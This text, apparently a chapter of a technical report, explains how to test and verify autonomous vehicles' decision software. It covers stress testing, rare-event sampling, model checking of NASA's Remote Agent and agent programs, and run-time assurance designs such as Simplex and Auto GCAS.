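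Likelihood matters because almost any system will fail if its surroundings are hostile enough, for example if an oncoming car swerves at the last moment. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) therefore defines the task as finding the most probable path through the simulator that ends in a failure. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. This lets the algorithm collect $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ as a reward at each step, where $x_t$ is the disturbance and $s_t$ is the state of the simulation. If the run ends without a failure, the algorithm receives a penalty proportional to how far it was from causing one.

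In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 among three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

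Several of the failures depended on timing differences of a few seconds. In one, ACAS X told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. The simulated pilot took five seconds to respond, and in that time the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began the climb from underneath. The instruction to reverse came too late. The two aircraft would have been safe on nearly the same courses if they had crossed a little earlier or later. A tester covering pairs of conditions would have had no particular reason to try that timing.

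These counts are not failure rates, because Lee and colleagues started the encounters from positions likely to lead to trouble and the algorithm then steered them toward failure. An encounter in which the search found no failure is also inconclusive, because the search may have missed one.

The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X side by side with TCAS, the older system it was to replace, and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which only one of them failed. Among 27,000 paths, they found 28 in which only ACAS X failed. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. A team updating the survey vehicle's software could use the same comparison to find situations that the old version handles but the new one does not, which an improvement in average performance would hide.

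*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to pick the disturbances, found likelier failures than the tree search used for aircraft, and did so more efficiently. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the search tends to find accidents that no driver could have avoided, and to repeat the same kinds. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures. For the survey vehicle, a tester could rerun each failure six times and force a different subgoal at the critical decision point. If the vehicle is lost all six times, the software's choice at that point was not to blame.

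The search also depends on hints about how close it is to a failure. Without them, the algorithm may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never cause a failure, as *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) explains. In tests on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian, an exploration algorithm called go-explore found collisions without knowing the distance between the two, in scenarios that other learning methods could not solve. Collisions and the survey vehicle's charge reserve have natural measures of closeness, but a goal-reasoning failure such as a poor decision to inspect an object does not, so a tester has to invent a measure or use a method that works without one.

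### Estimating how often failures happen

Whoever approves a system will also want to know how often it fails. The simplest way to estimate this is to sample situations at random, in realistic proportions, and count the failures, but rare failures take many runs to measure. If a failure has probability $p$, the relative error of the estimate after $n$ runs is about $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that reducing the error to 1 per cent takes ten million runs. Fast simulators sometimes make this practical. Lee and colleagues cite a comparison of ACAS X and TCAS over some 75 million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near-collision was about 3.6 in 10,000 for ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 for TCAS.

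*Importance sampling* needs far fewer runs. Testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses this estimator:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_0(X_i)}{p_\theta(X_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X_i)\le\gamma\}$$

Here $X_i$ is the $i$-th simulated situation, $p_0$ is how probable it is in reality, and $p_\theta$ is how probable the testers made it. The function $f$ measures safety, for example as the smallest distance to another vehicle. The last term equals 1 when that measure is at or below the failure threshold $\gamma$, and 0 otherwise. Each failure therefore counts for less the more the testers raised its probability.

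Suppose strong currents occur on 1 per cent of the survey vehicle's missions, and testers include them in half of 1,000 simulated missions. The vehicle runs out of power in 40 of the 500 missions with a strong current and in none of the others. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0008, or 8 failures in 10,000 missions. If the testers had used realistic proportions, about ten of the 1,000 missions would have had a strong current, and the vehicle would probably have failed once or not at all.

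The weights can also make the estimate less accurate. A mission in an ordinary current has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single failure among those 500 missions would have raised the estimate from 8 in 10,000 to about 28 in 10,000. Importance sampling is therefore precise about dangers that the testers made more common in the tests, but can be badly wrong about a danger they made rarer. If they leave out a condition altogether, the estimate won't include any failures it causes.

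Testers often do not know which conditions to exaggerate. The *cross-entropy method* finds them by running a batch of situations, selecting those that came closest to failure, adjusting the sampling to produce more like them, and repeating. The 2018 work on rare-event simulation applied this to the starting positions and speeds of other road users and to the settings that control how they drive. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extended the method to sequences of decisions, which suits failures that build up over several steps.

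The estimate depends on $p_0$, the assumed mix of real conditions, no matter how good the sampling is. If strong currents occur on 5 per cent of missions instead of 1, the estimate for the survey vehicle rises fivefold, to 40 in 10,000, even though the vehicle is the same. Operators can check the assumption against records of past missions, but an opponent who chooses the conditions to his own advantage follows no fixed distribution.

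### From the simulator to the sea

All these methods need a simulator, and a simulator fast enough for a million runs has to leave things out. The Department of Defense advises testers to alternate between large batches of rough tests and small numbers of accurate ones. The rough tests show where the system clearly succeeds or fails. Testing those cases further would teach little, so testers use the accurate, expensive tests for the cases in between. They start with single components, such as the camera and the software that recognises targets, and work up to the whole vehicle. For the survey vehicle, a team might simulate 100,000 missions, replay 200 of the decision points on the vehicle's own computer, and run 20 cases at sea.

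| Kind of test | What is real | What is simulated | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | The decision software | The vehicle, the sea and the ships | Poor choices across a great many situations |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and the vehicle's computer | The sensor signals and the sea | Decisions that come too late |
| Mixed live and simulated | The vehicle and the water | Ships and other hazards | Reactions to events too dangerous to stage |
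| Live trial on a test range | Everything, with events that testers arrange | Nothing | Effects missing from the simulator |

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, engineers connect the vehicle's own computer to a simulator that supplies its sensor signals in real time. Software that chooses a subgoal in half a second on a large workstation may take ten seconds on the vehicle's small processor, and by then the situation has changed.

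The Department of Defense notes that some decision software runs properly only in real time. A thousand 30-hour missions would then take one computer more than three years, so testers have to use many computers or simulate only the hours around each decision. In *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) instead trained a faster program to imitate the vehicle's software. Testers who do this are searching for failures of the imitation, so they have to check whether the original software fails in the same situations.

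Mixed tests put a real vehicle in the water and feed some simulated events into its sensor data. For example, the survey vehicle could begin its ascent in an empty bay while its sonar software receives the echoes of a simulated ship. Testers can then see how the vehicle responds, with its actual momentum and delays, without risking a collision. However, the test leaves out the ship's wake and engine noise unless someone has modelled them.

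For aircraft, the Department of Defense also suggests testing on increasingly expensive stand-ins. The same decision software might run first in a physics model, then on a small uncrewed aircraft such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then on the X-62A VISTA, a modified fighter, and finally on the aircraft it is meant for.

Testers validate the simulator by comparing its results with real-world results for the same cases. The Department of Defense tells them to compare the spread as well as the average. Suppose the survey vehicle takes an average of 62 minutes to finish a lane both in the simulator and in sea trials, but the standard deviation is 2 minutes in the simulator and 9 at sea. If lane times follow a bell curve, about 7 in 100 lanes at sea will take longer than 75 minutes, while practically none will in the simulator. A charge reserve that looks generous in simulation would then be too small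 at sea.

When accurate tests contradict the large batch of simulations, the Department of Defense considers the usual cause to be a flaw in the simulator's models or assumptions. Testers fix the flaw and rerun the affected simulations. The department also recommends using simulators that the government owns and runs independently of the developer, and revalidating them whenever the system or its surroundings change. Validation covers only the uses that testers have checked, so a simulator that predicts travel times well may still be useless for predicting what the sonar will detect.

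### Failures that exist only in the simulator

An algorithm that searches for failures will find the ones that are easiest to cause, and these may come from mistakes in the simulator. If the simulated sonar wrongly returns no echo from steep rock, the search will soon find cases where the survey vehicle crashes into steep rock. A more powerful search will be better at finding such mistakes.

The ACAS X results include milder cases of this. Some of the near-collisions required pilots to fly far more aggressively than they normally do, and the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make such blunders rarer. For another near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions. But the same search exposed a real fault. ACAS X aircraft agree in pairs on which will climb and which will descend, so with three aircraft, each could receive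 conflicting messages from the other two. All three then followed the same climb rate and gained no separation. The developers already knew of this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

Defenders of search reply that testers rerun a sample of the cases live. Mullins did this with a real underwater vehicle at the US Navy's Keyport test facility, in field tests designed partly from the search results. The tests covered five boundaries, including the points at which the vehicle entered a no-go area, gave up on a waypoint and aborted its mission.

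Reruns near a boundary need careful interpretation, because small differences change the outcome. Mullins found in simulation that slight errors in the position estimate could greatly change when the vehicle decided to return home. Suppose the survey vehicle turns back instead of starting a lane once its charge falls to 24 per cent in the simulator, but to 25 per cent in the sea. Rerunning a simulated case at sea with 24.5 per cent charge would give the opposite result, although the simulator was nearly right. Testers learn more by running cases on both sides of the boundary and measuring how far it shifts between the simulator and the sea.

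Live reruns answer the objection about false alarms, but they do much less to find failures that the simulator hides. If the simulator omits the weed that fouls propellers, for example, no search will find the failures that weed causes. To catch such omissions, testers have to repeat at sea some of the cases that the vehicle passed in simulation, including ones that no search picked out. Even then, if one in ten of the simulated passes were wrong, there would be a 12 per cent chance that twenty such trials would reveal none of the errors. The trials are also limited to conditions in which a crew is willing to launch the vehicle, so they reveal least about storms and strong currents, where the simulator is most likely to be wrong.

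## Proving properties of the decision-making software

Engineers can sometimes prove that the software that ranks and picks the survey vehicle's subgoals will never make a forbidden choice, which even a million clean simulated missions do not show. If the program is small enough, a computer can check every situation it can get into. Proving mathematically that software has a stated property is called *formal verification*.

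### How model checking works

Researchers have used *model checking* more than any other form of verification on programs of this kind. It needs a model, which lists the possible states of the software and its surroundings and the steps between those states. It also needs a property written in *temporal logic*, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, such as □ ("at every moment from now on") and ◇ ("at some moment from now on").

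Suppose a toy version of the survey vehicle starts with four units of charge. A lane uses one unit. The journey home uses one unit in slack water and two in a strong current, and the current may change after any lane. The software starts another lane whenever it has at least two units, because a lane and a journey home in slack water use two. The engineer wants to prove this:

$$\Box(\text{at sea} \rightarrow \text{charge} \ge \text{charge needed to get home})$$

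The checker starts at launch and follows every possible step, recording the states it visits so that it explores none twice. The vehicle can be at sea with one to four units of charge, in either current, which makes eight states. The property fails in the state with one unit left and a strong current. The checker then prints the steps that led there: three lanes, followed by a change in the current. The engineer can replay this *counterexample* to see what went wrong.

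If the engineer raises the threshold for starting a lane to three units, the vehicle always turns for home with two units left. Only six states at sea remain, and the property holds in all of them. Once the checker has no new states to visit, it has proved the property for this model. But if a real current made the journey home use three units, the vehicle would run out of power on the way, even though the proof would still be valid.

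### The Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent software, which flew on Deep Space 1, shows what the method can find and how it can miss a fault. Its *executive* carried out plans by running many tasks at once. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied the SPIN model checker to part of the executive in April and May 1997, two years before the flight (*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*).

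Tasks could conflict, for example if one needed the camera on and another needed it off. Each task therefore had to lock a condition, such as "camera on", before relying on it. A background program slept until something changed, then compared the locks with a database of the spacecraft's condition. If a locked condition had failed, it interrupted the tasks that depended on it. Havelund and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and tried to prove two properties. Every task should release its locks before it ends, and every task should eventually learn of a failure that affects it:

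$$\Box(\text{condition broken} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{tasks informed})$$

Both proofs failed, and the counterexamples revealed five errors. Four arose because tasks interrupted one another at unexpected moments, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The programmers agreed that they would probably not have found the errors otherwise. SPIN explored 3,000 to 200,000 states in each version of the model, taking at most about 20 seconds. Building the model by hand took about 12 person-weeks.

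One of the mistakes was in the background program. Before going to sleep, it checked whether anything new had happened. If a fault occurred after that check but before the program was asleep, the signal arrived while nothing was waiting for it, so the program went to sleep and missed the fault. Havelund and colleagues suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

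Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. The next morning, according to SpaceDaily (1999), it failed to send an expected command to shut down the ion engine. The executive had stopped, although the spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy. Two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, which is a *deadlock*. The cause was the same mistake as in 1997, but in a different piece of code. One task had checked for new signals, found none, and missed the one that arrived before it went to sleep.

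The team found the fault by late that afternoon. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives were already complete. A new six-hour run that Friday achieved the rest. The engineers also wrote a repair, but the mission team decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had hardly been tested and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

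More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had not triggered the deadlock. Testers do not control the exact order in which tasks take turns, so they could have run the same scenario many more times without seeing the deadlock. Nayak and colleagues managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic testbeds.

Havelund's group then tested whether model checking could have caught the error. They obtained the code on the Friday without being told where the fault was. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the others built a model from those lines. By Sunday morning the checker had found the deadlock. The search was not quite blind, because people in both groups had noticed that the code resembled the mistake from 1997.

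The programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 check ended, and that check was a trial of the method, not an attempt to clear the whole executive. A proof covers only the version of the code that engineers modelled. The 1997 model also relied on informal simplifications. Every error SPIN found in the model was also in the real code, but if SPIN had found none, the real code could still have contained errors that the simplifications had removed from the model.

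Space agencies have not adopted the method widely for autonomy. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) reviews the autonomous software that NASA has flown and finds that teams relied mainly on testing and human review. With a few exceptions, the only formal methods they used were static analysers, which scan code for common mistakes without running it. The same was true of the planner, about 56,000 lines long, that engineers were preparing for the Perseverance rover. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the Space Shuttle's exceptionally well-checked software. At that rate, the rover's planner would still contain five or six defects.

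### Proving that a choice agrees with the software's beliefs

The Remote Agent errors concerned the timing of tasks and would have been errors whatever goals the spacecraft was pursuing. To check the choice of a subgoal, engineers have to describe the software's *beliefs* when it chose, meaning the statements it had recorded as true, correctly or not. They can do this for programs that store their beliefs and goals explicitly.

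*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) adds a symbol for belief to temporal logic. An ordinary safety property is □¬bad, which means nothing bad ever happens. The paper instead proves □**B**¬bad, where **B** stands for "the agent believes". If the proof succeeds, the agent never deliberately picks an option that it believes to be unsafe, though it may still do harm if it is mistaken.

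They settle for the weaker statement because nobody can model the real world completely. Their checker gives the agent every combination of the chosen inputs, including ones that seem absurd, so it doesn't need a model of the sea or the road. When they checked a car's cruise control, for instance, they included the case in which the driver is reported to be braking and accelerating at once, which a broken sensor could produce.

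For the survey vehicle, an engineer could turn the charge requirement into a property of this kind:

$$\Box(\mathbf{A}_v\,\text{start lane} \rightarrow \mathbf{B}_v\,\text{enough charge})$$

Here $\mathbf{A}_v$ means that the vehicle takes an action, and "enough charge" means the charge the requirement demands, such as the 28 per cent calculated earlier for one lane. Suppose the battery gauge reads 30 per cent, but the true figure is 22. The vehicle starts the lane and, against a current of 1 kilometre an hour, gets home with about 9 per cent. It has violated the original requirement but not the property, because it believed it had enough charge.

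To prove that the vehicle really has enough charge, the engineer needs another premise:

$$\Box(\mathbf{B}_v\,\text{enough charge} \rightarrow \text{enough charge})$$

Together, the two statements imply that the vehicle never starts a lane without enough charge. But the second is a claim about gauges and currents, so engineers have to support it with measurements. An onboard monitor can also check some such premises during the mission. Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in making these assumptions explicit, since a detailed simulator tends to hide them in its code.

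In the simplest example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped in rubble. Researchers proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that it will find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the two may never be in the same square at the same time. A tester who ran the simulation only with stationary casualties might never have noticed that the conclusion depends on the person staying still.

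Dennis and colleagues also checked software for satellites flying in formation, which its developers had already tested in simulation and on a physical rig. The checker found cases that those tests had missed, in which information changed very quickly. In one, a report of a newly broken thruster arrived after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. The team added new plans to handle such cases.

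This is good evidence that the method finds real faults in decision-making code, but the method is slow. With no thruster failures, the checker explored 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of three thrusters could fail, it explored 16,609 states and took an hour and 19 minutes. A stronger property, that the satellite would still reach its position after repairing a fault, was practical to check only when the researchers let just one thruster fail.

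SPIN checked many more states in seconds during the Remote Agent work, but it was checking a simplified model. Dennis and colleagues ran the actual agent program through their checker. This avoids the risk of translating the program into a model incorrectly, but each state takes much more computation.

### Using the checker to make the plan

Engineers can also use a model checker to make plans, because it can find a route to a good state as well as to a bad one. For example, an engineer can check whether the vehicle can survey every area and return to the recovery point. If it can, the checker prints the steps, which serve as a plan.

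Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *GRAVITAS*, built a goal-reasoning system on this idea for the REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped survey vehicle. They score each plan by adding a reward for every area surveyed and subtracting a penalty for energy used, and the checker looks for the plan with the highest total. Recovery earns a far larger reward than all the surveys together, so a vehicle short of power gives up survey areas before it gives up recovery. The weights need to be chosen carefully, because if survey rewards are smaller than the penalties for the energy the surveys use, the best plan is to survey nothing.

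The checker can also detect conflicting goals. In one example, the vehicle has to surface to report by satellite but also avoid a hostile ship nearby. The checker finds no sequence of actions that achieves both. When the engineers add the option of moving away first, it finds one.

Because the plans come from a formal model, Bride and colleagues could prove that none of them has the vehicle hit an obstacle, run out of battery, or surface within three units of distance of a hostile vessel. These proofs cover only the plans, and conditions at sea can differ from what a plan assumes. In a simulated mission with three areas, the software estimated that the first would take 14,400 units of energy, but a strong current raised consumption to 23,284. The battery proof had assumed the lower figure, so the vehicle's safe return depended on replanning. The software increased its estimates for the rest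 of the mission by 62 per cent and dropped one of the two remaining areas.

The model itself can also contain mistakes. Bride and colleagues' sample code lets the vehicle set off on a leg if its remaining energy is at least equal to the distance, but then subtracts the distance multiplied by the energy used per metre. If each metre used two units, the vehicle could set off with half the energy it needed. A separate check that the energy never falls below zero would expose the mistake, so it is worth verifying even a model that looks too simple to be wrong.

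Planning in this way is fast for small missions. On a chip of the kind fitted to the vehicle, choosing the order of five areas took 0.16 seconds. When the checker also had to choose where to enter and leave each area, the time rose from 0.14 seconds for two areas to 3.2 for three, 40 for four and 291 for five. At its cruising speed of 5.4 kilometres an hour, the vehicle would travel about 440 metres while waiting for the five-area plan. Bride and colleagues judged the detailed version practical only for fewer than three areas, although replanning in their three-area simulation took about a second. They leave the exact path and the steering to other software, which they did not verify.

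### Generating decisions from a specification

*Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) describes how to verify robot decision-making specified in vGOAL. Engineers specify each robot's beliefs and goals and the logical rules for when an action is allowed and what it changes. An interpreter derives the robot's decisions directly from this specification. A translator turns the same specification into a model for standard model checkers, and Yang and Holvoet prove that the model behaves the same way as the specification. This removes the weak point of the 1997 Remote Agent check, in which people had simplified the code by hand.

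They tried it on a warehouse system in which three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off point. To avoid collisions, the robots compete for permission to enter each location. The properties included that battery levels and locations are safe in every reachable state, and that at least one error-free course of events leads to all the deliveries. The delivery property is a modest guarantee, since it allows other courses of events in which the robots never finish.

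| System checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, no thruster failures | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Satellite, one thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Satellite, any of three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Three warehouse robots, one delivery each | 1,799 | 1.5 minutes |
| Three warehouse robots, three deliveries each | 45,743 | 7 hours 21 minutes |

The satellite and warehouse checks ran on different computers and covered different properties, so their times are mainly useful for showing growth within each system. Researchers call this growth *state explosion*. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so thirty such facts allow more than a billion.

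Engineers can find faults faster by splitting the full check into smaller ones. For the largest warehouse case, Yang and Holvoet ran eleven such checks, three with a single robot and eight in which each of the three robots had one goal. Together these took 25 minutes, while the full check took more than seven hours. An error in any of them shows that the full specification is faulty. Even if all eleven pass, the full system could fail in a way that appears only when robots move from one delivery to the next while competing for space, so a proof still requires the full check.

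Faster computers help only to a limited extent, because the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Chien also notes that formal languages are poor at representing the geometry, continuous quantities and multiple timescales of space missions, that specifications can themselves be wrong, and that few people have the expertise to write them well.

### Neural networks and language models

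All these proofs depend on software whose beliefs and rules engineers can read. A neural network has no such beliefs or rules. It is a long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers, so verifiers instead work out what range the outputs can take if the inputs stay within a given range.

A network with two units shows the method. The input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

$$y = \max(0,\,2x-1) + \max(0,\,1-2x)$$

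An engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1 on its own, so adding the separate limits gives only $y \le 2$, which is too loose. The verifier splits the range at $x = 0.5$. The first unit is always zero below that point and the second is always zero above it, so $y$ is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the property.

Verifiers of larger networks repeat the same two steps, bounding and splitting. A network with $n$ units of this type can have up to $2^n$ cases, but good software rules out most of them without examining each one. By 2025, such tools could settle such questions for small control networks. For some much larger image classifiers, they could prove that slight changes to a particular picture would not change its label.

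Verifying a neural network is useful when the network converts speed and charge into a steering command, because an engineer can state the acceptable outputs for every range of inputs. It helps much less with the survey vehicle's sonar. A verifier might prove that a little noise does not turn one recorded ship into a rock, but that proof does not cover the different image the next ship will produce. A general proof would need a formula for which sonar images contain ships, and the vehicle uses a network largely because no one has such a formula. Engineers tend to treat the network's answer as an input to the decision software and prove properties of what follows. The belief "no ship nearby" may still be false, with the same consequences as a faulty battery gauge.

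Proving properties of language-model planners is harder still, because the models are enormous and their inputs include any sentence an operator might type. It is more practical to check each plan before the vehicle acts on it, which takes far less work than proving a property of every plan a model could write.

GRAVITAS includes a procedure that would suit this purpose, though Bride and colleagues designed it for fast, untrusted conventional planners. The checker runs the planner's proposed sequence of actions through the verified model. If the model allows the plan, it has the same proven properties as a plan the checker generated itself. Otherwise, the software rejects it and the planner must propose another. The accepted plan may not be the best one available, and the vehicle needs a safe fallback if every proposal fails.

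This arrangement would stop a language model from sending the vehicle through a known obstacle, but it would not catch a misunderstanding of the task. Suppose an operator asks the vehicle to look over a wreck without disturbing it, and the language model translates this into a close inspection at full speed. If the formal model has no term for stirred-up sediment, the checker will approve the plan.

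## Enforcing limits while the system runs

A check made before the vehicle acts can't account for what happens afterwards, such as a current that strengthens halfway along a lane. Run-time assurance repeats the check throughout the mission and can overrule the planner at any point. For this to work, engineers have to prove that a program much simpler than the planner will detect in time that the vehicle is approaching a limit, and that a simple backup can then keep the vehicle within it. They don't have to prove anything about the planner itself.

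Some F-16s already have a system that takes control from the pilot to prevent a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force had begun fitting in 2014, predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In an autonomous vehicle with this design, an unproven planner takes the student's place. It controls the vehicle nearly all the time, but the protection doesn't depend on its decisions being right.

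### How the backup takes over in time

In a common version, the software repeats four steps many times a minute or even many times a second:

1. The planner proposes what to do next, such as continuing along a lane.
2. The monitor predicts where that would leave the vehicle a moment later, and in what condition.
3. From that predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup, such as a direct journey home, and checks whether it would stay within every limit.
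4. If it would, a switch lets the planner's proposal through. Otherwise the backup takes control.

The vehicle therefore only moves into states from which the backup still works. If the backup works at launch, it will still work after every step of the mission. This guarantee holds only if the predictions are accurate and, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, the monitor and backup run in every control cycle. A monitor that crashes along with the planner's computer gives no protection.

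The monitor has to act well before the vehicle reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues explain why with a car heading for a wall. If the car is travelling at 20 metres a second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. By the time it is 20 metres from the wall, braking can no longer prevent a collision. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres first, so the backup has to start at least 35 metres away.

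The *recoverable states* are those from which the backup can still keep the system within its limits. If $A$ is the set of states that break no limit, and $\phi_b(t,x)$ is the state reached after the backup has run for time $t$ from state $x$, then

$$R=\{x : \phi_b(t,x)\in A \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}$$

The monitor cannot simulate the backup forever, so it simulates only until the vehicle reaches a condition it can safely maintain, such as standing still for a car or flying in a circle for an aircraft. The set $R$ depends on the backup as well as the vehicle. A car whose backup can swerve as well as brake can recover from closer to the wall.

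Designers must also decide when the planner gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the state is recoverable, it may head straight for the limit again, and control will switch rapidly back and forth between the two programs. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

### The survey vehicle's energy rule

Suppose the survey vehicle has 2.0 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of charge left and is 12 kilometres from home. The operator has set a fixed reserve of 0.4 kWh instead of the percentage used earlier. In still water the vehicle uses 0.12 kWh per kilometre, so it needs

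$$12 \times 0.12 + 0.4 = 1.84 \text{ kWh}$$

The vehicle has 0.16 kWh to spare and may continue briefly. A 5-kilometre lane uses 0.6 kWh, so the monitor has to reject any lane that ends as far from home as it began. The vehicle can still travel up to about 670 metres further out for an inspection, because the spare energy must cover the extra distance in both directions.

Now suppose that a current of 1 kilometre an hour runs against the vehicle on its way home, slowing it from 5 kilometres an hour to 4. The cost rises to 0.15 kWh per kilometre, and the vehicle needs

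$$12 \times 0.15 + 0.4 = 2.2 \text{ kWh}$$

The battery still holds five times the reserve, but it is too late for a monitor to preserve that reserve by turning the vehicle back. Even if the vehicle turns back now, it will reach home with only 0.2 kWh.

The answer depends on the estimate of the current. It changes when consumption reaches 0.133 kWh per kilometre, which corresponds to a head current of only half a kilometre an hour. Using consumption measured on the way out to predict the return can make the estimate less accurate. If the same current had been pushing the vehicle along on the way out, the vehicle would have recorded 0.10 kWh per kilometre. A monitor that assumed the same consumption for the return would calculate that the vehicle needed 1.6 kWh when it actually needed 2.2 kWh.

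A cautious designer could have the monitor always assume a current of 1 kilometre an hour, as the earlier charge requirement does. At 12 kilometres out, the vehicle would then turn for home when its charge fell to 2.2 kWh. On days with no current, it would survey about 3 kilometres less than it could.

This rule is also harder to enforce than a rule against hitting the ground, because the journey home takes longer. An F-16's pull-up takes seconds, but the survey vehicle needs two and a half to three hours to get back, and the tide may turn in that time. Hobbs and colleagues note that predictions can become less accurate as the backup manoeuvre gets longer.

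### What engineers certify

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. Engineers certify the backup controller and the module that switches between controllers, but not the advanced controller. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). A complex controller flies the plane, and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the plane within the 747's flight envelope.

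ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269, turned the idea into an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM is a standards organisation, and it published the first version in 2017. The parts that it requires would look like this in the survey vehicle:

| Part | In the survey vehicle | Must engineers assure it? |
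|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The software that ranks and picks subgoals | No |
| Input manager | Checks on the battery, speed and position readings | Yes |
| Safety monitor | The forecast of charge on arrival | Yes |
| Switch | The link that passes on one set of commands | Yes |
| Recovery function | A fixed procedure for going home | Yes |

ASTM defines bounds the system must never cross and, inside them, a threshold at which the backup takes over. If the backup takes over and the system still crosses a bound, the run-time assurance has failed. The standard also requires designers to work out the system's *coverage*, the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one backup can deal with it. If the survey vehicle's monitor works to a depth of 200 metres but its backup works only to 150, the coverage ends at 150.

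The assured parts can be small enough for the proofs described in the previous section. They also stay the same when the planner changes, so a developer can retrain or replace the planner without repeating most of the approval work. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the backup. In this kind of design, the vehicle keeps the last route that passed the check and follows it if the backup fails to produce a new one. The paper's case studies included neural networks that provably avoided collisions among groups of F-16s despite occasionally giving unsafe commands.

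None of this certifies the quality of the planner's choices. If the survey vehicle's planner proposes a forbidden lane at every decision point, the backup will bring the vehicle home safely each time, but the vehicle will never produce a map. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function, and Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers still need some confidence in the planner. The record of takeovers is useful evidence about the planner. If the backup takes over on 30 of 100 missions, either the planner is poor or the takeover threshold is too cautious.

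A monitor is also limited to enforcing what it can calculate from measurements, such as charge, depth and distance from a boundary. It can't calculate whether an odd sonar echo is worth an hour of the vehicle's time. Designers can place monitors at several levels, from steering up to task assignment, and a monitor at the top level could enforce the earlier rules about which subgoals the vehicle may start. But the Department of Defense warns in its 2025 guidebook that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions, and checking it in real time, is a significant challenge.

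Unnecessary takeovers do harm as well. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last moment when a recovery could clear the ground. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

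### Evidence from flight

Much of the public evidence on AI-controlled jets comes from the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The aircraft has monitored over 200 limits since long before it carried AI. When it approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that these trips had made every test of the "completely unproven robots" no riskier than a normal F-16 flight.

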